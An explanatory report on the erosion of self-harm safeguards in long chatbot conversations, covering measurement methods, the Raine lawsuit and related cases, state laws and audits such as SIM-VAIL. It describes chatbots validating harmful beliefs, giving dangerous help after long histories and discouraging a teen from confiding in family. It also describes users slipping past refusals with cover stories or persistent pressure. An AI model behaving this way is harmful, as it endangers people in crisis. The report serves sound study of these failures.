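# Erosion of self-harm safeguards in long and repeated chatbot conversations

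## How self-harm safeguards work in a chatbot, and what it means for them to erode

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. People use these chatbots for work and study, and many also bring them personal troubles. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, cite a UK survey of 2,028 people in which 33% had used an AI assistant for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. They also cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

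The companies have built safeguards for such moments. These are meant to produce a protective response, which is a reply that recognises the risk, withholds dangerous help and steers the person toward support. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that these safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. Erosion means that the earlier conversation has made a protective response less likely than it would otherwise be at the same level of present risk. Several other faults look much the same in a transcript, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a chatbot produces a reply.

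### How a chatbot produces a reply

Each turn of a conversation consists of one message from the user and the chatbot's reply. The model carries nothing over from one turn to the next. OpenAI tells developers that each request for text is "independent and stateless", so the software has to resend the earlier messages with each new one. At turn 200, the model receives the previous 199 turns and the newest message, and generates its reply from all of that text.

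When a model writes a reply, it can take into account only the text that fits in its context window. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows*, everything in the request counts toward the limit, including earlier messages, attached documents, and the system prompt. The system prompt contains the developer's instructions and comes before the conversation, and the user normally does not see it. Each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. Recent Claude models have a window of one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), enough for several novels. When a conversation outgrows the window, a chat application may drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary. The guide also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the amount of text increases.

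Some products have persistent memory, which keeps information about a user from earlier conversations and supplies it in later ones. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved details and the user's standing instructions among the sources, and says that ChatGPT looks for relevant material when it is likely to improve a reply. Starting a new chat with memory on therefore does not remove all earlier context.

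Training fixes the numerical settings inside a model, and chatting with it does not alter them. If replies at turn 400 are systematically worse than replies at turn 1, the cause lies in the text that has built up in the context window or in the software around the model. The safety training is still in place, but it has less effect on the output when the input looks different. Models also usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a good reply once and a poor one the next time. Researchers therefore run the same conversation repeatedly and count how often each occurs. Peart and colleagues ran each version of their conversation 30 or 100 times, depending on the model's cost.

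### The layers of protection

The first safeguard is safety training, which changes the model itself so that it refuses to give dangerous help and responds with care. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers. The company judges what is appropriate from people's feedback and its own description of the character Claude should have. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it added a method that teaches the model to give a partial or general answer when full detail could be unsafe.

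The next safeguard is the set of instructions in the system prompt. A company can rewrite these far faster than it can retrain a model, so it often uses them for repairs. When Anthropic tested its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, it found that some responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models, and it dealt with most of the problem by updating the system prompt on Claude.ai. Anthropic publishes these prompts, for example in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). A commentary, *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026), highlights a new line that bars Claude from telling anyone that self-harm works or helps, even when the person has said so first. Such a repair protects only the product whose system prompt includes it, because another company that builds an app on the same model writes its own system prompt and may leave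 the line out.

A classifier is a separate model that labels messages or replies by risk and can trigger a block or another action. On Claude.ai, a small classifier scans active conversations for signs of suicidal thinking, including in fiction, and shows a banner with sources of help. OpenAI also runs classifiers on its model's replies and automatically blocks those flagged as going against the safety training, with stronger protections for minors. A classifier can also trigger a change to the model's instructions. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes adding text to the system prompt when a classifier detects a problem, though its example concerns spam and malware.

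Many of these safeguards aim to refer users to a person or service outside the chat. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer users to the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and an international directory elsewhere. Anthropic has Claude encourage users to seek help in the reply itself, and also shows the banner, whose contents come from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a network of helplines. The difference between the reply and the banner matters for erosion because a banner can still appear beside a reply that no longer recommends outside help. Peart and colleagues note that California and New York now also require developers of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts, but they object that neither law covers distress that emerges indirectly and gradually.

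The last group of safeguards consists of product features around the conversation. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* also describes re-routing sensitive conversations to safer models, and its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes an optional feature that notifies someone the user has chosen.

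A long history affects some of these layers more than others. Safety training and the system prompt both act through the reply, which the model writes from all the accumulated text. A classifier that scores one message at a time gives the same message the same score at turn 5 and turn 500, though it can be wrong both times. OpenAI lists classifiers that underestimate severity as a separate problem from safeguards weakening in long conversations. Most published tests cover only some of the layers. Peart and colleagues queried the models through a developer interface with no system prompt, and Anthropic leaves the system prompt out of its suicide and self-harm evaluations to see the model's underlying tendencies, so their figures describe the trained model more than the finished product.

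### Measuring erosion

For a given message and a given history, erosion is a difference between two probabilities:

*erosion = P(protective response to the message in a fresh chat) − P(protective response to the same message after the history)*

If a model gives a protective response in 97 of 100 fresh chats and in 80 of 100 chats that begin with a certain history, the estimated erosion is 17 percentage points. An estimate of zero means the history made no difference, and a negative estimate means it made protective responses more frequent.

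Whether safeguards appear to erode depends on what the scorer counts as a protective reply. A crisis number alone does not make a reply protective. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a late reply in a simulated conversation that gave two crisis lines but also validated the user's harmful beliefs, and it counts the reply as a failure. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer by Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) for the non-profit Partnership on AI, makes the related clinical point that a system that displays a number and ends the conversation is not necessarily giving adequate support. A researcher who checks only whether a hotline appears could miss a decline in the rest of the reply.

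"With the present risk held equal" is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. If the history contains new evidence of danger, the right reply to the last message changes, and the two probabilities are no longer comparable. One way to check this is to ask practitioners what reply they would expect in each condition. Peart and colleagues asked two mental health support workers to do this for a related comparison, and found that the expected reply was nearly always the same.

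A fair test then needs to send the same message under three conditions: with no history, after a long neutral history, and after an equally long intimate one. The neutral history might cover recipes and spreadsheets, and the intimate one family, love affairs and old embarrassments, with warm replies. The neutral history is needed because a researcher who compares only a fresh chat with a long intimate one cannot tell whether length or intimacy caused a drop, and the remedies differ. The difference between the fresh and neutral results gives the effect of length, and the difference between the neutral and intimate results gives the effect of the subject matter.

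Earlier studies show why the neutral condition is useful. Moore, Grabb and colleagues, in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025), placed the same test message after real therapy transcripts of different lengths and scored the replies every 50 turns. They chose transcripts in which the client had the same symptom as the test message, so greater length always meant more clinical content. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (2026), came closer to separating the effects of length and content. They inserted 400 statements, with or without suicidal thoughts, at depths of up to 200 speaker turns, and extended the test to 1,500 turns of different kinds of conversation for twelve leading models. Detection got worse with depth, but the changes depended on content as well as length. However,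 the models only had to classify the statements. A model might label the danger correctly and still write a bad reply, or mislabel it and write a kind and sensible one.

Comparisons also need to control for the chatbot's earlier replies. In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three chatbots the same disclosures, either gathered into one prompt or spread over a live five-turn conversation. The chatbots gave appropriate help in time in 21 of 24 cases with the gathered prompt and in 12 of 24 live conversations. However, the gathered prompt also included an instruction to consider all the information provided and left out the chatbot's earlier replies, so the design cannot isolate a cause, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

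Subtracting one benchmark score from another doesn't measure erosion. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of clearly risky single messages and in 86% of multi-turn scenarios. In a third test, it took over real conversations that an older model had sometimes handled badly, and it responded appropriately in 91% of cases. The takeover test is meant to be harder than the multi-turn test, yet the model scored higher on it. The three tests use different material, so the 12.6-point gap between the single-message and multi-turn scores doesn't show how much the safeguards decline.

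### Failures that resemble erosion

A first-message failure occurs when the safeguard is weak before the user and chatbot have any history. This seems to be rare when users disclose suicidal thoughts openly. The chatbots in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) uniformly recommended outside help after such a disclosure. Chatbots miss hints more often. Peart and colleagues cite a test in which the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thinking but only 51.9% of implicit ones. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation with simulated adolescents, adding an instruction about teenage users cut failures across all the safety criteria from 43.3% to 24.9%, but the chatbots still failed to respond to indirect suicide risk 52% of the time. If a model misses half of all hints both in a new chat and after a month of conversation,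 its safeguard is weak but has not eroded.

In deliberate circumvention, the user writes messages intended to get past the safeguard. Saltz and Leibowicz treat this together with decline over long conversations, describing a user who slowly gets a model to bypass its rules. The two can share a mechanism. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found that persistent pressure lowered the rate of safe replies from 85–100% at the start to 15–44% after about fifty exchanges, in tests on medical advice and weapons. Because these tests were adversarial, they do not establish what happens to a person who is only talking. In practice, the two kinds of user are hard to tell apart, because someone in despair may also disguise a request, and a reader cannot see intent in a transcript.

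Missed accumulation is the opposite of erosion in one respect. The latest message looks harmless, and an ordinary answer would be correct in a fresh chat, but earlier signs of distress give the message a more worrying meaning. That history should make a protective response more likely, but it does not. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes this kind of request.

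Peart and colleagues provided the cleanest demonstration of missed accumulation. They scripted a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks and wrote sets of five remarks suggesting depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The remarks appeared either all together at turn 21 or one at a time at turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, and a control conversation contained none. All versions were the same length, so length could not explain the outcome. When the remarks came together, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 gave a reply as strong as the support workers expected in 26–59% of conversations; when the remarks were scattered, they did so in 3–6%. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, the corresponding figures were 68–97% and 59–87%. These results are strong evidence of missed accumulation but not evidence of erosion, because the final message differed between the two versions.

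### An invented conversation

Suppose a woman called Dana spends several weeks in one long chat, first about job applications, then about her divorce and her quarrels with her sister. At turn 10 she writes that she sometimes thinks about ending her life, and the chatbot asks whether she is safe and gives her a crisis line. At turn 400 she writes the same sentence, and the chatbot says it understands, then goes back to her cover letter.

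This looks like erosion, but two replies from one conversation cannot settle it. The good reply at turn 10 may have been luck. The sentence also means something different the second time, since thoughts that come back after weeks are themselves a sign of risk. To find out, a researcher would send the sentence 100 times in a fresh chat, 100 times after 400 turns of neutral talk, and 100 times after 400 turns like Dana's with the earlier disclosure removed. The counts of protective responses might fall into any of these patterns:

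| What is happening | No history | Long neutral history | Long intimate history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard holds | 97 | 96 | 97 |
| Length erodes it | 97 | 80 | 79 |
| Intimacy erodes it | 97 | 95 | 70 |
| It was weak from the first message | 55 | 54 | 56 |

Differences of one or two in a hundred are within the play of chance.

If Dana instead invents a cover story at turn 400 to get information the chatbot has already refused her, and it complies, that is circumvention. If she asks for help wording a note offering her cat to a friend for good, the request would be innocent in a fresh chat, but after what she wrote at turn 10 it could be a warning sign. A chatbot that cheerfully polishes the note has missed the accumulation. The three-condition test would not detect this failure, because the note calls for no protective response in a fresh chat, so there is none to lose.

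### Exposure without erosion

Long conversations also produce more failures for a reason that has nothing to do with history: they contain more replies. Suppose that every reply to a risky message fails with a constant chance of 0.1%, independently of the others. The chance that all of the first *n* replies are sound is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, so

*P(at least one failure in n replies) = 1 − 0.999ⁿ*

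If each reply independently has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over 100 replies and about 63% over 1,000. This is true even though nothing has eroded and the thousandth reply is as safe as the first. If exactly one of the 1,000 replies fails, it is equally likely to be any of them, so there is a 90% chance that it comes after the first 100. A constant failure rate can therefore also produce a transcript in which a chatbot behaves well for weeks and then lapses.

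Erosion means that the chance of failure per reply rises. If it rises steadily from 0.1% at the first reply to 1% at the thousandth, the expected number of failures is about 5.5, compared with 1 at a constant 0.1%, and the chance of at least one is more than 99%, compared with 63%. The sign of erosion is that later replies fail more often. In this example, the last hundred replies contain between six and seven times as many failures as the first hundred, whereas at a constant rate the two would match. The share of conversations with any failure grows with length whether or not the rate rises, so a study that reports only that share cannot use its growth as evidence of erosion. Salmani and Lewis avoided this problem by scoring every reply at each depth and continuing after the first unsafe one.

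Replies in a real conversation are not independent. A bad reply stays in the context window and may make the next one more likely to be bad. In that case the history adds to the risk, and a calculation based only on the number of replies no longer describes it. Rare failures also require large samples to measure. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1%, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes roughly 23,000 replies in each condition. Experiments with 30 or 100 repetitions can detect a collapse in protection but would miss a doubling from such a low rate, which would still affect many people across millions of conversations.

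## What OpenAI admitted in 2025 and what the wrongful-death lawsuits argue

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI published its statement about long conversations the same day. The family's lawyers have since used the statement as evidence, though they also argue that erosion is not the main explanation for Adam's death.

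### The statement of 26 August 2025

In one paragraph of a longer post about users in distress, OpenAI said that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and can sometimes be less reliable in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of ChatGPT correctly pointing to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but giving an answer that goes against the safeguards after many messages over a long period. The company said it was strengthening its protections for long conversations, but was still "researching ways" to ensure that someone who disclosed suicidal intent in one chat would get an appropriate response in the next.

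The remark about reliability is a claim about erosion because it compares long exchanges with short ones. The example is weaker evidence of erosion, since a single bad answer after many good ones can also occur at a constant failure rate. OpenAI did not say how often the safeguards fail, after how many messages the decline begins, which models it affects, or what causes it. The post gives one measure of progress, which is that GPT-5 had reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o, the model Adam used, but this figure does not separate long conversations from short ones.

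Other developers have acknowledged related problems. In February 2023, a week after launching its Bing chatbot, Microsoft reported that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies outside its intended tone. Microsoft soon limited sessions to five turns. Anthropic has given developers a similar warning about long contexts. Neither company was talking about self-harm, so their statements make OpenAI's more plausible but don't confirm it.

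### Raine v. OpenAI

The fullest account of the family's case is the *First Amended Complaint*, which the law firm Edelson PC filed for the parents in October 2025. A complaint presents one side's allegations and quotes the parts of the chat logs that help that side.

According to the lawyers, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. Later that autumn he wrote about loneliness and about feeling nothing after his grandmother and his dog died. In December he told the chatbot he found the thought of suicide calming. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT began discussing suicide methods with him in January 2025, that he told it about several suicide attempts in March and April, and that it offered to help him write a farewell letter. He died on 11 April. The lawyers say his use grew from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours by March.

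They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a confidence score above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The lawyers say Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

These totals do not measure erosion. The figure of 1,275 would count any reply that gave a suicide hotline number, so it can't be used to tell how many replies were harmful. The rise in flags partly reflects how much more Adam was writing. The lawyers say he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, an increase about as steep as the rise in flags. The flags also concern Adam's messages, whereas erosion is a decline in the chatbot's replies. The lawyers rely mainly on excerpts for evidence about the replies.

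They say that OpenAI turned persistent memory on by default, that Adam left it on, and that it recorded his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". They argue that the model used such details to make its replies more personal, which gave Adam the illusion of a confidant who understood him better than any human could. They also argue that the accumulated evidence of danger had no effect, because OpenAI instructed the model to assume good intentions each time. These arguments could both be true if the stored details affected the tone of the replies but not the judgment of risk. The lawyers would need to know which details the model received with which messages to establish that.

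The lawsuits' central charge is that OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec instructed the model to offer support and crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". A revision in February 2025 moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations. The plaintiffs' lawyers accept that degradation over many turns is a real problem with ChatGPT, but they call OpenAI's emphasis on it "a distraction" from these changes.

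The old rule may have been narrower than the lawyers suggest. It covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which does not necessarily include a teenager's description of his own feelings. The lawyers also acknowledge that the 2025 version still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

In its November 2025 answer to the suit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also attributed any harm to misuse, citing terms that require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid users to bypass its safeguards. The referrals are compatible with the excerpts in the complaint, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and still provide dangerous help. Their timing matters more than their number.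 It would point towards erosion if the referrals became rarer as Adam's messages became more alarming, but towards a different kind of failure if they continued to the end alongside harmful replies.

### Erosion, circumvention and detection without action

The published excerpts do not show a clear decline from good replies to bad ones. The lawyers say that ChatGPT often gave no warning "even in a first exchange", which would be a failure from the first message. The quoted part of its reply to Adam's disclosure in December reassures him and does not recommend outside help. In March, by the lawyers' account, ChatGPT answered his explicit statements of intent by gently suggesting that he reach out, and then carried on talking. This is the reverse of the order in OpenAI's example, although the March messages were also much more explicit, so the risk was not equal. An expert witness could compare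 replies with and without the earlier messages, but would need the same version of GPT-4o, its hidden instructions and Adam's stored memories, probably from OpenAI.

One exchange in March looks like circumvention. The lawyers say that ChatGPT at first gave crisis resources instead of answering a dangerous question, then answered once Adam offered an innocent explanation. This supports OpenAI's misuse defence. The lawyers reply that the chatbot had itself suggested such an explanation shortly before, while acknowledging that he might be asking for personal reasons. If they are right, the exchange is also a case of missed accumulation, because ChatGPT should have given the explanation little weight after months of disclosures.

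The flagged messages support the charge that OpenAI detected signs of self-harm but did not act on them. According to the lawyers, OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation with Adam, notified his parents or required that he be transferred to human help, although ChatGPT does refuse requests for copyrighted books and lyrics. OpenAI's August statement partly explains this. The company sent conversations about harming other people to human reviewers, who could contact the police, but it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The failure was different for the last photograph Adam uploaded. The lawyers say OpenAI's moderation tool gave it a self-harm score of 0%. If so, the tool detected nothing for another system to act on.

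Acting on every flag would also have drawbacks. The lawyers cite OpenAI's claim that its moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Even if the tool wrongly flagged only 0.2% of harmless messages, it would produce two million false alarms for every billion such messages. The risk of false alarms is a stronger reason not to call the police over a single flag than to do nothing after 23 high-confidence flags on one teenager's account.

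### The liability argument

California law treats a design as defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A manufacturer can also be liable for negligence or for failing to warn of a danger. To hold OpenAI liable for the erosion of safeguards in particular, the Raines would need to argue that the company knew or should have known of the weakness, that it could foresee long use by people at risk, that it could have built a safer product, and that the weakness contributed to Adam's death.

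To show that OpenAI knew about the problem, the lawyers cite its statement that it had "learned over time" about it. They also cite the document OpenAI published with GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on single-prompt self-harm tests and 73.5% on multi-turn ones. Both were published in August 2025, four months after Adam died, and neither shows what the company knew while he was alive. This matters less to the failure-to-warn claim, which also covers dangers the company could have known about. The lawyers can argue that proper multi-turn testing before GPT-4o's release would have revealed the weakness.

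**Foreseeable use.** Long, personal conversations were an ordinary use of a product that remembered its users and invited them to continue. The lawyers quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledging that teenagers used ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". OpenAI can answer that its terms prohibited what Adam did and that hundreds of messages a day is far from typical, but uncommon use can still be foreseeable, especially with hundreds of millions of users. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a separate case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That defence would be harder to make in Adam's case, because the Raines allege that he stated his intentions openly and repeatedly.

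The lawyers propose a safer design that would include automatic refusals, end dangerous conversations, and refer users to human help. They cite the 2022 guidelines and the copyright blocks as proof that OpenAI could do this. One objection is that recognising a request for a book is easier than judging whether someone is in danger. Saltz and Leibowicz also raise the clinical concern that ending the conversation may leave a suicidal person without adequate support. If OpenAI used safety training to teach the model to refuse, a long history could weaken that refusal as well. A separate classifier that stopped the exchange would be less exposed to this erosion, but it could still misjudge the risk. A check outside the model, followed by support for the user, therefore best fits the alleged weakness.

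Causation is the hardest premise to establish. Suicide usually has several causes, and the complaint itself quotes Adam saying that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI can argue that he might have died even without ChatGPT, that he could have found the same information elsewhere, and that he disregarded repeated advice to get help. Courts have also often treated suicide as an independent act for which others are not legally responsible.

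To prove causation in California, the family must show that ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in Adam's death, meaning that it contributed in more than a remote or trivial way. It does not have to be the only cause. Their strongest evidence concerns moments when Adam seemed to want someone to intervene. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT discouraged him both when he considered confiding in his mother and when he wrote that he hoped someone would notice and try to stop him. A different reply at either point might have led a parent to intervene. This evidence is more persuasive on causation than the message counts because it identifies a specific decision that the chatbot may have influenced.

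Even so, it would not prove that erosion contributed. The family would also have to show that ChatGPT would have replied better without the preceding history. If GPT-4o would have given the same advice in a fresh chat, OpenAI could still be liable for a badly designed product, but not because of the weakness it described in August 2025. The complaint also quotes Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week probably discuss suicide with ChatGPT and still die by suicide. The estimate is weak evidence for either side about the chatbot's effect, because people already at risk are more likely to raise the subject.

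Two legal questions could narrow the case before a jury hears it. The first is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, and strict product liability covers only products. If a court agreed, the family's negligence claims could survive, but the family would have to show that the company acted unreasonably. The second is whether the law protects a chatbot's output as free speech. Futurism reported that Judge Anne Conway refused to accept that defence at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide. That suit was against Character.AI, a company that offers conversations with fictional characters. Her ruling does not bind California's courts, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026.

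### The litigation up to December 2026

In November 2025 seven more plaintiffs or families sued OpenAI in California. One suit concerns Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose parents allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI moved to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Including the Raines' case, five of the eight suits were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Like the Raines, the new plaintiffs blame persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms and sycophancy for creating dependency, so their case depends more on users' rapport with ChatGPT than on the number of turns in a conversation.

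On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy brought together twelve cases, including *Raine*, and paused them until a coordinating trial judge took over, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). The pause halted further argument over whether the claims were legally sufficient. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg declined to pause a separate wrongful-death case over two deaths because the state proceedings would not resolve all its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Neither procedural decision determines whether OpenAI is liable.

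In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December, 33 coordinated cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, and the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

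The family in that report are the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026. They allege that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death after he disclosed suicidal thoughts, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Unlike in *Raine*, the conversations about suicide took place at least seven months after OpenAI's statement, so the company could hardly argue that it was unaware that long conversations might weaken its safeguards. The Habibs would still have to show that this weakness, rather than some other fault, produced the replies their son received.

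State governments have taken a different legal route. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged minors from sharing personal matters with family or friends, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas sued both OpenAI and Altman later in October.

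Consumer-protection claims generally depend on whether a company misled the public, so the states may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. OpenAI's August 2025 statement suggests that its earlier assurances of safety were incomplete, but it also makes it harder for the states to argue that the company concealed the weakness afterwards. OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that no system can be perfect and pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and age-specific protections, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

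### What the law requires after the first referral

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. To let such a chatbot engage with users, a company must maintain a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts or mention self-harm, and the company must publish details of the protocol.

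The duty to maintain the protocol has no limit on the number of turns, so a company could not reasonably claim that showing a hotline at turn 10 was enough if the chatbot then gave dangerous help at turn 400. But the law does not specify whether the chatbot must recommend help again after the user declines it, or how the rest of the reply should change. It also does not require companies to test whether their safeguards keep working in long conversations. It does require regular break reminders for minors, but these address the length of use rather than the quality of the replies.

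From July 2027, companies must also report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. That total will not show whether safeguards erode, because it could rise with more users or better recognition of risk even as protective responses became less likely late in a conversation. A more useful report would give the share of risky messages that received a protective response at different points in a conversation. The law also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so courts may eventually have to decide what an adequate protocol requires in a long conversation.

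New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires AI companions to have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. "Addressing" could mean more than repeating a phone number, but the law does not specify what should follow the referral. Peart and colleagues criticise the gap for users who only hint at distress, who may never trigger even the first referral under either state's law.

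## Independent tests of whether protection declines over a conversation

OpenAI gave no figures for the weakness it described in August 2025, and the chat logs in the lawsuits are excerpts that one side chose. Outside researchers have since run tests, nearly always with a simulated user (a script or a language model that plays a person in distress). Most of these tests find that a chatbot's replies get worse as the conversation goes on. The tests are much weaker evidence that length causes the decline, because in most of them the simulated user also grows more desperate or insistent from turn to turn.

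In an early test of consumer chatbots, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, examined ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with a Stanford Medicine laboratory, according to Axios' *Chatbots unsafe for teen mental health support* (2025). Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) reports that the chatbots often answered clear mental health prompts appropriately in brief exchanges. In longer conversations that resembled the way teenagers use them, "safety guardrails weakened over time", and the chatbots missed hints and became distracted. This closely matches OpenAI's own description, but it is a qualitative judgement, whereas later studies scored replies turn by turn.

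### The SIM-VAIL audit

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of this kind. Its automated audit, SIM-VAIL, uses 30 user profiles written by three psychiatrists on the team. Each profile combines one of five vulnerabilities with one of six aims. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The aims include getting the chatbot to confirm a harmful belief, approve a risky action or become the user's main source of support.

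Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times against each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, for a total of 810 conversations. Its instructions were to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a safety failure, but not to ask for step-by-step instructions for self-harm. Conversations ended when the simulated user judged that it had obtained a failure, or after ten turns, and their median length was eight turns. Judge models then scored the chatbot from 1 to 10 on 13 measures, including overall "concerning behavior" and poor handling of self-harm.

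To check the scores, the team asked 27 doctors to rate 375 of the exchanges. The correlation between the doctors' ratings and the judge model's was 0.49, where 1 is perfect. That is modest, but higher than the correlation of 0.41 between two doctors who rated the same exchange. The judge model's scores are therefore about as reliable as a second doctor's, and its averages over hundreds of conversations are more reliable than any single score. None of the ten doctors who named a specialty was a psychiatrist. One of the study's psychiatrists rated a third of the full conversations, and his ratings matched the judge model's more closely, though he had also helped design the test. Microsoft, which employs another of the researchers, paid for the doctors' ratings. Its Copilot chatbot was not among the nine tested.

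Concerning behaviour rose with turn number. The rise was steeper when the simulated user had mania or psychosis and more gradual for depression, OCD and insecure attachment. It came earliest and most sharply when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or wanted it to glorify an extreme state of mind. Weilnhammer and colleagues then grouped the conversations by the shape of their scores:

| Trajectory | What happened to concerning behaviour |
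|---|---|
| Low risk | It stayed low throughout |
| Gradual escalation | It built up over successive turns |
| Early escalation | It appeared after the first turn and stayed high |
| Recovery | It rose and then fell |

Gradual escalation is the pattern that most resembles OpenAI's account. In early escalation, the safeguard fails almost immediately, leaving little protection to erode, and in recovery, protection increases over the conversation. The four groups also overlap considerably, scoring 0.32 on a standard measure of how cleanly groups separate, with a maximum of 1. They are therefore better read as a convenient description than as four distinct kinds of conversation.

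Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, at 1.02, which is almost the lowest possible. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. At least one reply before the end scored 7 or more in 518 of the 720 conversations with the other eight chatbots, compared with two of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 90. Because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also played the users, the team repeated the test with GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest.

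Newer versions generally scored better than older ones from the same company, with Grok as the exception. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem, at least over ten turns. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the individual scores are a poor guide to the chatbots people use now.

### When ordinary support reinforces a vulnerability

To explain the rise, Weilnhammer and colleagues propose that a reply that would help most people can reinforce the process that keeps a particular person unwell, and that each similar reply reinforces it again. They call this a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, which gives SIM-VAIL its name.

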